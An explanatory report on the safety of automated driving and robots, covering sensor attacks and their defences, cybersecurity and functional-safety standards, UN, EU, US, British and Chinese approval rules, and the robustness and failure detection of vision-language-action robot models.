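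A car ten metres ahead cannot vanish between two lidar scans, so another defence, which takes fewer resources, is to check that detections are consistent over time. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested make little use of this. One of them combines four scans, and it missed the target about 47% of the time when a single attacked scan followed three clean ones. When a clean scan followed three attacked ones, it missed the target about 15% of the time. The detector gave the most weight to the latest scan, so it recovered quickly, but a single attacked scan could easily mislead it. A separate tracker could keep track of the missing car for longer, but not of a pedestrian whom the lidar had never detected, as in the tests by Sato and colleagues.

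Attackers find it harder to deceive several sensors at once than to deceive one. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) compare the position a robot calculates from lidar with the movement its inertial sensors measure. An attacker's laser cannot reach the inertial sensors, and the comparison detected attacks on the lidar and reduced the position error they caused. But inertial estimates drift, so they can replace lidar only briefly.

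Combining sensors in one network is not the same as checking one against another. LoGoNet, which combines a camera with lidar, still accepted 37% of the false vehicles. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes how hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision when the combined result depends mostly on the lidar. A safer design detects objects separately with each sensor and compares the results. However, *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that such checks assume disagreements are rare and indicate an attack. The paper describes how mirrors can create false lidar objects. Ordinary reflective surfaces can have similar effects without an attack, and glare can make a camera miss an object that the lidar detects.

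The car should slow down whether or not a disagreement is an attack, so it does not have to detect which it is. An attacker could exploit this to hold up traffic, but that is usually less harmful than hiding a pedestrian from the car.

### What the cybersecurity rules cover

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to manage security from design until the end of support. They have to list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, rate the possible harm and the feasibility of each attack, and decide how to treat the risk. The standard doesn't prescribe particular defences or set a success rate that a perception model must achieve under attack. One of its example rating methods gives the lowest feasibility to attacks that require physical access, which is reasonable if the attacker has to open the car but not if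 they can put a sticker on a public sign.

UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified security management system and must show for each type of vehicle that it has assessed the risks, tested its protections and can detect and respond to attacks. An annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider. Most concern servers, communications, software updates and stored data, but the list also includes false satellite positioning signals and sensor manipulation, such as holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not mention altered road signs or false lidar objects. The manufacturer must also assess any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask about these attacks, but might not.

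American law requires manufacturers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide updates and list their software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends analysing possible attacks on the whole system and testing it against them. This covers an intruder who alters the video in a remote operation. Encrypting the video and checking that it comes from the right camera would defend against this effectively, whatever the weaknesses of the robot's control policy. The guidance is not aimed at altered objects in front of the camera, but a separate FDA draft on AI devices, from January 2025, names inputs crafted to deceive a model as a threat.

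The rules for cars and medical devices thus deal well with intrusions into a computer but leave physically altered scenes largely to the manufacturer's judgement. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, does not fill this gap because it excludes cybersecurity threats. It covers a stop sign half hidden by snow, but if someone has put stickers on the sign to deceive the car, the safety and cybersecurity teams may each assume that the other is responsible. The manufacturer should assign such cases to a specific team and test the car with both kinds of sign.

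### Whether rare attacks deserve attention

None of the crashes and recalls described earlier involved an attacker. One reason is that someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign or throw a stone from a bridge, which takes less skill and also endangers human drivers. Also, the lidar equipment used by Sato and colleagues was expensive, and most of the sticker attacks failed on production cars. Spending on detecting glare, floods and school buses will probably prevent more injuries in the next few years than spending on defences against stickers.

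But a record without attacks is weaker evidence of safety than a record without accidents. The calculations for SRT-H and Waymo assume that future trials resemble past ones, whereas an attacker can wait for suitable conditions, repeat an attack that works and publish it for others. The rate of attacks can therefore rise from zero within days. If a fleet shares software, the same pattern may work on every car. Sato and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could want to damage the reputation of an entire robotaxi service by causing a visible failure, a motive that stone-throwers do not have.

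Manufacturers should rank attacks by how much an attacker would need to spend and how much harm could follow, and give little weight to how often they have happened. An attack that keeps a speed limit off the dashboard of a car with an attentive driver can wait. Attacks that hide a pedestrian from a driverless car or alter the video in an operation are more urgent, because nobody may notice before someone is hurt. Some of the most useful defences also help when there is no attacker. A map that records where the stop signs are helps when stickers, snow or a tree hides one, and an independent second sensor helps in glare as well as against a laser.

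## Safety standards and approval rules for automated driving

When an automated car misses a pedestrian, the cause will usually be accidental rather than an attack. Standards bodies cover these accidental failures in several documents, which deal with broken parts, unsuitable designs, training data and the argument that connects the evidence. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Approval rules are laws that determine whether a company may sell an automated car or run it on public roads.

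### One missed pedestrian and five standards

When a driverless car heading into the setting sun brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps into the road, the relevant safety standard depends on why it braked late.

| Standard and edition | Subject | Cause of the late braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Functional safety | The chip that controls the camera's exposure had failed |
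| ISO 21448 (2022) | Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) | The camera worked but could not show a person against the sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety and artificial intelligence | Hardly any training images showed pedestrians in low sun |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation | Nobody had tested the complete car facing the sun |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety case | The company had claimed without good evidence that the car could cope |

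Papers sometimes cite outdated editions of standards. For example, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) refers to ISO/PAS 21448, a provisional version that the full standard replaced in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are also provisional, so ISO could publish them with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian, for severity from 0 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) from 0 to 4, and controllability (how hard it is for people to prevent the harm) from 0 to 3. If no rating is 0, the sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in town rates 3 for severity and 4 for exposure.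 If an attentive driver can usually brake in time, controllability might be 2, which gives ASIL C. A driverless car has nobody to brake, so controllability is 3, which gives ASIL D.

At ASIL D, random hardware failures that lead to the hazard should occur less than once in 100 million hours. A second exposure chip or a check for overexposed images can help meet this limit. The limit does not cover pedestrians that the neural network misses while the camera is working, even if it misses one in a thousand in low sun.

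ISO 21448 covers these misses. In its terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, and the weakness it exposes is a functional insufficiency. The weakness may lie in performance, if the sensor cannot handle so much light, or in the specification, if it does not require the car to slow when facing the sun. The remedy could be a better sensor, a lower speed or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading while a level 2 system steers.

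If the network is the weak point, engineers have to examine its training data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how requirements from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lead to safety requirements for the AI system, and how those lead to requirements for its data under ISO/PAS 8800. Suppose a developer has a million images, 2% of them show low sun, and 5% of those include a pedestrian within 50 metres. Only 1,000 images show both conditions. If one in ten of these shows a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, the network has 100 examples of what may be the hardest case. The developer therefore needs a minimum number of images for each important combination of conditions, because a requirement for a million images overall would hide this gap.

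ISO/TS 5083 applies to the complete automated driving system, which can fail even if each part meets its own requirements. UL 4600, an American standard, lists the topics that a safety case has to address, including many that developers tend to forget. It requires no minimum detection rate or particular road test. A camera-only car or one with three types of sensor could conform, as long as the evidence supports the claims in its safety case.

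### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | Pedestrian crossing in daylight | Pedestrian in front of the setting sun |
| Developers do not know it | Pedestrian on stilts, whom the car happens to detect | Pedestrian hidden by sunlight that a glass façade reflects onto a wet road |

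Developers deal with a known hazard by changing the design or excluding the scenario from the ODD, then testing the car to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown hazards, which they can do by driving long distances on varied roads, varying the conditions at random in simulation, studying crash reports, or looking for combinations of conditions that might defeat each sensor. The glass façade becomes a known hazard when a test driver reports it, and a known safe scenario once engineers have made the car slow down there.

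A software release can make a known safe scenario dangerous. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses until a release in August 2025. A city can also add a type of vehicle or road marking that no developer has seen. The search for unknown hazards therefore has to continue for as long as the cars are in service.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers cannot count the hazards they have not discovered. Driving without a crash puts an upper limit on the total risk, including the risk from those hazards, but showing that the risk is low takes a very large amount of driving. In a note on acceptance criteria, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the same calculation as for Waymo's death rate, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving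 day and night would need 3.4 years, and they would have to use essentially the same software throughout.

One indirect measure is how often the cars still meet a new kind of surprise, meaning an event that the safety analysis had not foreseen. Suppose surprises of kind i occur λᵢ times per mile. The probability that this kind has not yet appeared after m miles is exp(−λᵢm), so new kinds are still appearing at the rate

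r(m) = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢm).

The number of kinds of surprise that have appeared exactly once is m·r(m) on average. Developers can therefore estimate r by dividing that number by the miles driven, without knowing any of the λᵢ. This is called the Good–Turing method. If 40 kinds have occurred exactly once in a million miles, the next new kind should come after about 25,000 more miles.

Two fleets can start with the same number of surprises and have very different prospects:

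| | Ten fairly common kinds | 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Surprises at the start | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Kinds found in the first million miles | 10 | About 100 |
| New kinds after that | One per 220 million miles | One per 10,100 miles |

Even when engineers fix each kind of fault as soon as it appears, one team can do ten times as much work as another and gain almost nothing from it. A long list of corrected faults is therefore poor evidence that few remain. The rate at which new faults appear is better evidence.

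The surprise rate differs from the crash rate because many surprises are harmless, while a rare one may kill. It also counts only the surprises somebody notices, so a car that never detected a pedestrian may record an uneventful trip. Companies can also track near misses, hard braking, traffic violations and disagreements between sensors. For low sun, a useful measure would be how often lidar detects a pedestrian at least a second before the camera does. All of these measures miss hazards that leave no trace in the data.

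### Scenario tests and simulated cameras

Engineers can describe a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out at sunset, by a set of variables instead of waiting for it to happen. These might be the sun's height and direction, the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and clothing, and the wetness of the road. If each of these six variables has ten values, the scenario has a million versions. A test track can cover perhaps a few dozen, and simulation has to cover the rest. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) draws on European projects that have worked on scenario-based methods, including StreetWise, from the Dutch research organisation TNO.

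The results need weighting by how often each version occurs. Suppose the simulated car hits the pedestrian in 2% of low-sun encounters and 0.01% of all others, and that low sun accounts for 1% of encounters. The overall risk is

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003,

or three collisions in 10,000 encounters. Two thirds of them happen in the 1% of encounters with low sun, so that is where engineers should improve the car first. A scenario missing from the catalogue adds nothing to this sum, however dangerous it is.

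The simulator also has to reproduce how the sensor behaves. The simplest sensor models pass the driving software a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. They are useful for testing the planner but can't test how the software handles glare, because it never receives an image. A physical camera model calculates how sunlight passes through the windscreen and lens, where it creates flare, when a pixel reaches its maximum value and how the exposure control reacts.

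To validate such a model, engineers drive a real car towards a dummy in low sun and measure the positions of both with separate instruments. They rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the simulated images with the real ones, for instance by contrast and number of saturated pixels. Then they run the same detection network on both sets, because images can look alike to a person and still affect a network differently.

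Equal error rates are not enough. Suppose engineers record 200 approaches and simulate each of them:

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected on the track | 179 | 9 |
| Missed on the track | 9 | 3 |

The network misses 12 pedestrians (6%) in both the real and simulated tests, but the simulator reproduced only three of the 12 real misses. Engineers who used it to find the dangerous sun angles would mostly correct the wrong ones. A model that passes this test in low sun may fail in fog, so validation has to cover every condition the developer uses the simulator for.

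### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, adopted global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind. They do not cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

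The forum voted twice because there are two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Under that agreement, the rules are a Global Technical Regulation, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

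The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's 62 member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object.

The rules depend less on fixed tests than most vehicle regulations do. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the main parts of the January draft.

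The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production and the cars' whole time in service, with regular internal and external audits. Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety division in 2018, would have had trouble passing. But an audit may establish only that a procedure exists, not that people follow it. Uber had a rule about phone use, for example, and its operators broke it. One proposal for the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would replace "effective communication channels" with the "existence" of such channels.

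The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Under the draft regulation, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and the car must respond to relevant objects, but the regulation sets no detection distance or error rate. Under the proposed guidance, the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must explain how it applies this benchmark. The manufacturer could simulate how quickly such a driver would brake once a pedestrian appears, or examine whether the car behaves as a careful driver should. The two methods can give different results in low sun. A car that keeps its speed up but brakes faster than a human may pass the first but fail the second, because a careful driver would have slowed down before anyone appeared.

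Manufacturers must support the case with track tests, road tests and simulation, and show that their simulations are credible. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The draft also includes animals in its scenarios and lists their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so an assessor ought to notice the gap if a network has no label for dogs. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

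Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and correct the hazard analysis. Each car must record safety data in a standard format that others can read. This should help avoid the late and incomplete crash data seen in the Tesla investigation, although the authorities will still depend on the manufacturer to recognise most events.

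### Low sun at the edge of the permitted domain

The draft requires manufacturers to describe the ODD by location, road type, speed, weather, lighting and other traffic. It does not require a particular sensor or limit how much of its view a camera may lose. For the pedestrian at sunset, the manufacturer can include low sun in the ODD and show that the car detects people early enough for its speed. Alternatively, it can exclude low sun, but then the car has to recognise that it is leaving the ODD and respond safely.

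An operating limit that excludes low sun is easier to check than one that excludes fog. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, without using the camera, and slow down before it turns a corner into the light. This calculation does not predict reflections from buildings, and the car would sometimes slow down when clouds cover the sun, so it still needs a monitor for the camera image.

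The regulation separates features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security vendor AUTOCRYPT, adds that a car with the first kind of feature must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. In April 2026, SAE International objected to a passage in the draft guidance that implied a lower standard for features without a fallback user. Its proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would have both kinds aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD.

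It would have been better for the robotaxis stranded in Wuhan to stop in a safe location, but a car blinded by the sun may not be able to find one. It may have to choose between stopping in its lane, where another car could hit it from behind, and changing lanes with a degraded camera. A second type of sensor, or a record of the surroundings from just before the glare began, would make changing lanes safer. The rules are worded generally, so the manufacturer makes this choice, and the assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports it.

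The official guidance, meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently, will probably come after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. For the next version of the rules, the European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to an October entry on GlobalAutoRegs. The outages in Wuhan and San Francisco make the need for such a plan clear.

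### Approval in the United States, the EU, Britain and China

| | Before the car is on the road | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer certifies compliance itself; some states require permits | Crash reports, federal investigations and recalls |
| EU | Authority approves the vehicle type | Manufacturer monitors and reports; authorities can restrict or withdraw approval |
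| Britain | Vehicle approval and authorisation as self-driving | Continuing duties for the company; independent incident investigators |
| China | Mandatory national standard from July 2027, with standardised test scenarios | Manufacturer remains responsible for safety; authorities can order recalls |

American manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no regulator approves the vehicles first. Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires new light vehicles from September 2029 to pass tests of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. But as of late 2026, none of the standards set requirements for the software that drives an automated car, so a car with a steering wheel and pedals can comply even if that software drives badly. Vehicles without such controls have been harder to bring to market, because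 many standards assume a human driver. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes NHTSA's research on how 81 of the standards apply to new designs. Congress is considering changes to the process for exempting vehicles from the standards, according to Covington's *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026).

NHTSA oversees automated driving mainly after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and the agency can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did with Waymo and Cruise. This lets companies introduce new technology quickly and gives regulators data from real roads, but it exposes other road users to faults that haven't been found yet.

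The United States voted for the UN rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a process for adopting them or explain why they won't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, which is hard to reconcile with judging whether a safety case is convincing. A bill introduced in February 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

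In the EU, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The Commission's 2022 regulation required an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of the safety concept, tests, and reports on vehicles in service. It originally applied to small series of fully automated vehicles, for uses such as passenger transport within a fixed area. Approval before sale could catch a car that cannot detect people at sunset, but a later update can introduce the same fault. The authority therefore also has to examine how the manufacturer tests new software.

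Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the system is in control, a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. Withholding or falsifying important safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

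China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types with level 3 or level 4 systems from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the user of a level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes to reach a minimal risk condition, whereas SAE's definition of level 3 allows it to stop in its lane.

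The Chinese industry ministry told Beijing Daily (2026) that the national standard covers the core of the UN rules but adds more detailed requirements for each level, user training and a uniform set of test scenarios. Uniform scenarios allow comparison between manufacturers and stop a weak car from passing on persuasive documents alone. However, developers can train for scenarios that are public and never change. An authority could prevent this by varying the sun angle, clothing and timing without announcing the changes.

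### Confirmation bias in safety cases

The UN and British approaches leave manufacturers to argue that their own cars are safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to support a conclusion tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

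A military accident supports her concern. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. The safety case was long and orderly, which probably led people to trust it more than they should have.

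Probability theory offers a way to recognise evidence that only seems to support a claim. The value of a test result E depends on the ratio

P(E if the car is safe) / P(E if the car is unsafe).

Suppose a safe car misses 0.1% of pedestrians in low sun and an unsafe one misses 5%. The safe car has a 99% chance of detecting all ten pedestrians in ten tests, and the unsafe car has a 60% chance, so a perfect result is only 1.7 times as likely from the safe car. With a hundred tests, it is about 150 times as likely. If the company tests the cars at midday instead, both will probably pass every time. A perfect result is then about equally likely from either car, so even a thousand successes would be almost no evidence of how well a car detects pedestrians in low sun.

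Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case includes attempts to disprove it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers record reasons why a claim might be false and must resolve them. For the claim that the car detects pedestrians in low sun, one reason would be that all the test pedestrians wore bright clothes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes building the safety argument during development, starting with the requirements. This is better than writing it at the end, when changing the car is expensive and the engineers have a strong motive to defend what they have built.

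Independent assessors can also look for missing evidence. UL 4600 requires independent assessment, and Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers check a model before deployment, using data that its developers did not use for training. An assessor is less independent if the manufacturer pays it and chooses which records it sees, so assessors should be able to inspect raw data and run tests that the manufacturer has not seen. Smaller authorities may not have enough specialists for this work, and where countries recognize each other's approvals, a weak assessment in one can put the car on the roads of many others.

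Safety performance indicators, another part of UL 4600, can show that a claim in the safety case was wrong after the cars enter service. Each indicator connects a claim to a measurement and a limit. Suppose one claim is that the car detects pedestrians too late in at most one of every 1,000 encounters in low sun. That limit would allow an average of three late detections in 3,000 encounters. If there are nine, the claim is very probably false, because a car that met the limit would do this badly only about 0.4% of the time. The company can then restrict driving at sunset before anybody is hurt.

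The company has to decide in advance on each indicator's limit and how it will respond to a breach, or it may explain away bad results. Uber's spot checks on its operators' phone use could have served as an indicator, but the cars kept driving despite the violations. Someone also has to compare the car's recordings with those of another sensor, because an indicator based on the car's own detections will include a pedestrian the car detected late but omit one it missed entirely.

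## General-purpose robots in changed surroundings

A carmaker can state which roads and weather it designed a car for. Stating such limits is harder for a robot meant to follow any instruction in any kitchen or warehouse, because its operational design domain would have to cover countless objects, rooms and tasks. Many developers of such robots now use vision-language-action (VLA) models. In simulated tests since 2025, just moving a camera has cut the success rate of some of these models from over 90% to under 20%.

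### From an instruction to an arm movement

A VLA model receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot", and usually the robot's joint positions as well. Developers start with a network that has already learned to relate images to text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open-source model, predicts one arm movement at a time. π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence, turns random numbers into a sequence of movements, much like the diffusion policy for suturing.

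Knowledge of language and images should help general-purpose robots with tasks that nobody demonstrated, but so far it helps only partly. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, reports that the models controlling these robots succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training and in 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones.

### Moving the camera, the object or the words

Developers usually report results on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see.

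*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for five of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
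| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| π0-FAST | 86 | 66 | 25 | 63 | 73 | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 |

The score on unchanged scenes is a poor predictor of the other scores in the row. π0 and UniVLA differ by one point on unchanged scenes but by 54 points when the image is noisy.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps when the outside camera is moved or blacked out. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 60% of runs after the outside camera had moved, compared with 17% for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67% of runs.

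Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, but this does not show that the models understood the new wording. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the soup.

Zhou and colleagues got similar results by changing the objects. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. An instruction made of random letters produced nearly the same movement as the real one.

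They also measured how far they could move an object before the robot failed. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, which is 20 cm if the simulator's unit is a metre. π0.5, a newer model with more varied training data, still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. A robot that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on also failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

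These results suggest that the networks had largely memorised movements for particular scenes. LIBERO encourages this, because a network can score almost perfectly by repeating a movement if the object is always in nearly the same place. The failures therefore partly reflect the training data, and the same type of network might do better with more varied demonstrations. They matter for safety whatever their cause. A robot that reaches for the place where a bottle usually stands may also do so when somebody's hand is there, even if nobody has attacked the model.

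### The models of 2026

Newer models perform much better under such changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, which both chooses movements and predicts how the scene will change. The model succeeded in 98.2% of runs on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5. When the arm started in a different pose, the change that had reduced π0's success rate to 7%, it succeeded in 96.2% of runs. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain a problem.

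*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model, ABot-M0, scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. Its developers had not trained it on the changed scenes, so the LIBERO-Plus score is better evidence of robustness than a score from a model trained on them. LIBERO-Plus has been public since 2025, and developers can now tune their models to it, as they did with LIBERO.

How much a method helps may also depend on the underlying network. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method, JAM, with a baseline on the same 1,506 changed tasks. With one network, there were 71 moved-camera tasks where JAM succeeded and the baseline failed, and 9 where the reverse happened. With another network, the counts were 31 and 28, so JAM made almost no net difference on these tasks.

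Even the better models fail several times as often in changed scenes. ΔWAM's failure rate rises from 1.8% to 12.2%, and ABot-M0's from 3.25% to about 20%. These results come from a simulator, where a dropped jar does no harm. A robot that failed in one of eight attempts in a real kitchen would need a way to recognise when an attempt is going wrong.

### Detecting failure while the robot works

The detector in *SAFE* reads the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, just before the model turns them into a movement. A small additional network, trained on successful and failed runs, converts these numbers into a failure score in less than a millisecond. The detector is based on the idea that failing runs produce similar numbers whatever the task.

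The researchers tested the detector on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Its AUROC, the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, was 87% on tasks used in its training and 64% on three tasks that were not. Guessing would give 50%. The best simpler method reached 60% on those three tasks, and the results varied by about five points with the choice of tasks, so most of the detector's advantage disappeared on new tasks.

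In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. In one simulated test, the detector had predicted 40% of the failures by the end of the first step. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so it was probably responding to starting scenes in which the model often fails. Such an alarm could still be useful, because the robot could be stopped before it touches anything.

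Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) propose FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The method needs no examples of failure and combines two signals. For one, which measures how unfamiliar an image is, they train a network on images from successful runs to imitate the output of another network with fixed random weights. The two outputs differ more on unfamiliar images.

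FIPER also has the policy generate many plans for the same scene and measures their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. If half the plans pass 5 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 5 cm to the right, their variance is 25 cm², but their entropy is only ln 2 = 0.69 because there are two groups. If the plans are spread evenly over ten positions across the same 10 cm, the variance falls to about 8 cm², but the entropy rises to ln 10 = 2.3. Entropy correctly rates the even spread as more uncertain, while variance rates it as less uncertain, which is a weakness of the ensembles described for suturing.

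FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high. In tests on real robots, it detected every failure in two tasks, but it also raised false alarms in 30% of successful runs when folding a rope into a pretzel shape and in 7% when pushing a chair under a table. The alarms came after about a third of the maximum running time with the rope and a quarter with the chair. Each task had only 20 test runs. Ten of the rope runs were failures, and detecting all ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The robots also used policies trained for a single task, not VLA models.

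*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) extends SAFE by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. The paper evaluates the detector by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector on a real arm | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
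|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST scores higher than SAFE with both models, but with π0 its F1 is lower than that of a detector that always raises the alarm. This is partly because F1 doesn't count correct silence during successful runs, and well over half of the runs failed, so a constant alarm was usually right. The scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some of which nobody would use. Still, a detector with an F1 of 0.54 either misses many failures or raises many false alarms.

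The detectors described so far judge the robot's current state. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts the result of a proposed movement, and raises an alarm if either the current scene or the predicted one looks like a failure. The paper compares the method with its predecessors on ten long tasks from LIBERO. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The alarm time is a percentage of the run, and a missed failure counts as 100%.

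| Detector | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Average alarm time, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Average alarm time, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 69% | 64% | 87% | 38% |
| FIPER | 81% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| ReAP | 77% | 33% | 87% | 40% |

ReAP warned about twice as early as SAFE with OpenVLA, but had no such advantage with π0. Because the warning times are given as a percentage of the running time, readers cannot tell whether the alarm came before the object fell, and so whether the robot could have prevented the fall.

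### What a conformal threshold promises

All four detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Researchers often use conformal prediction for this. In its simplest form, they record n successful runs and note the highest score in each. They sort these n numbers and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the highest acceptable share of false alarms. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

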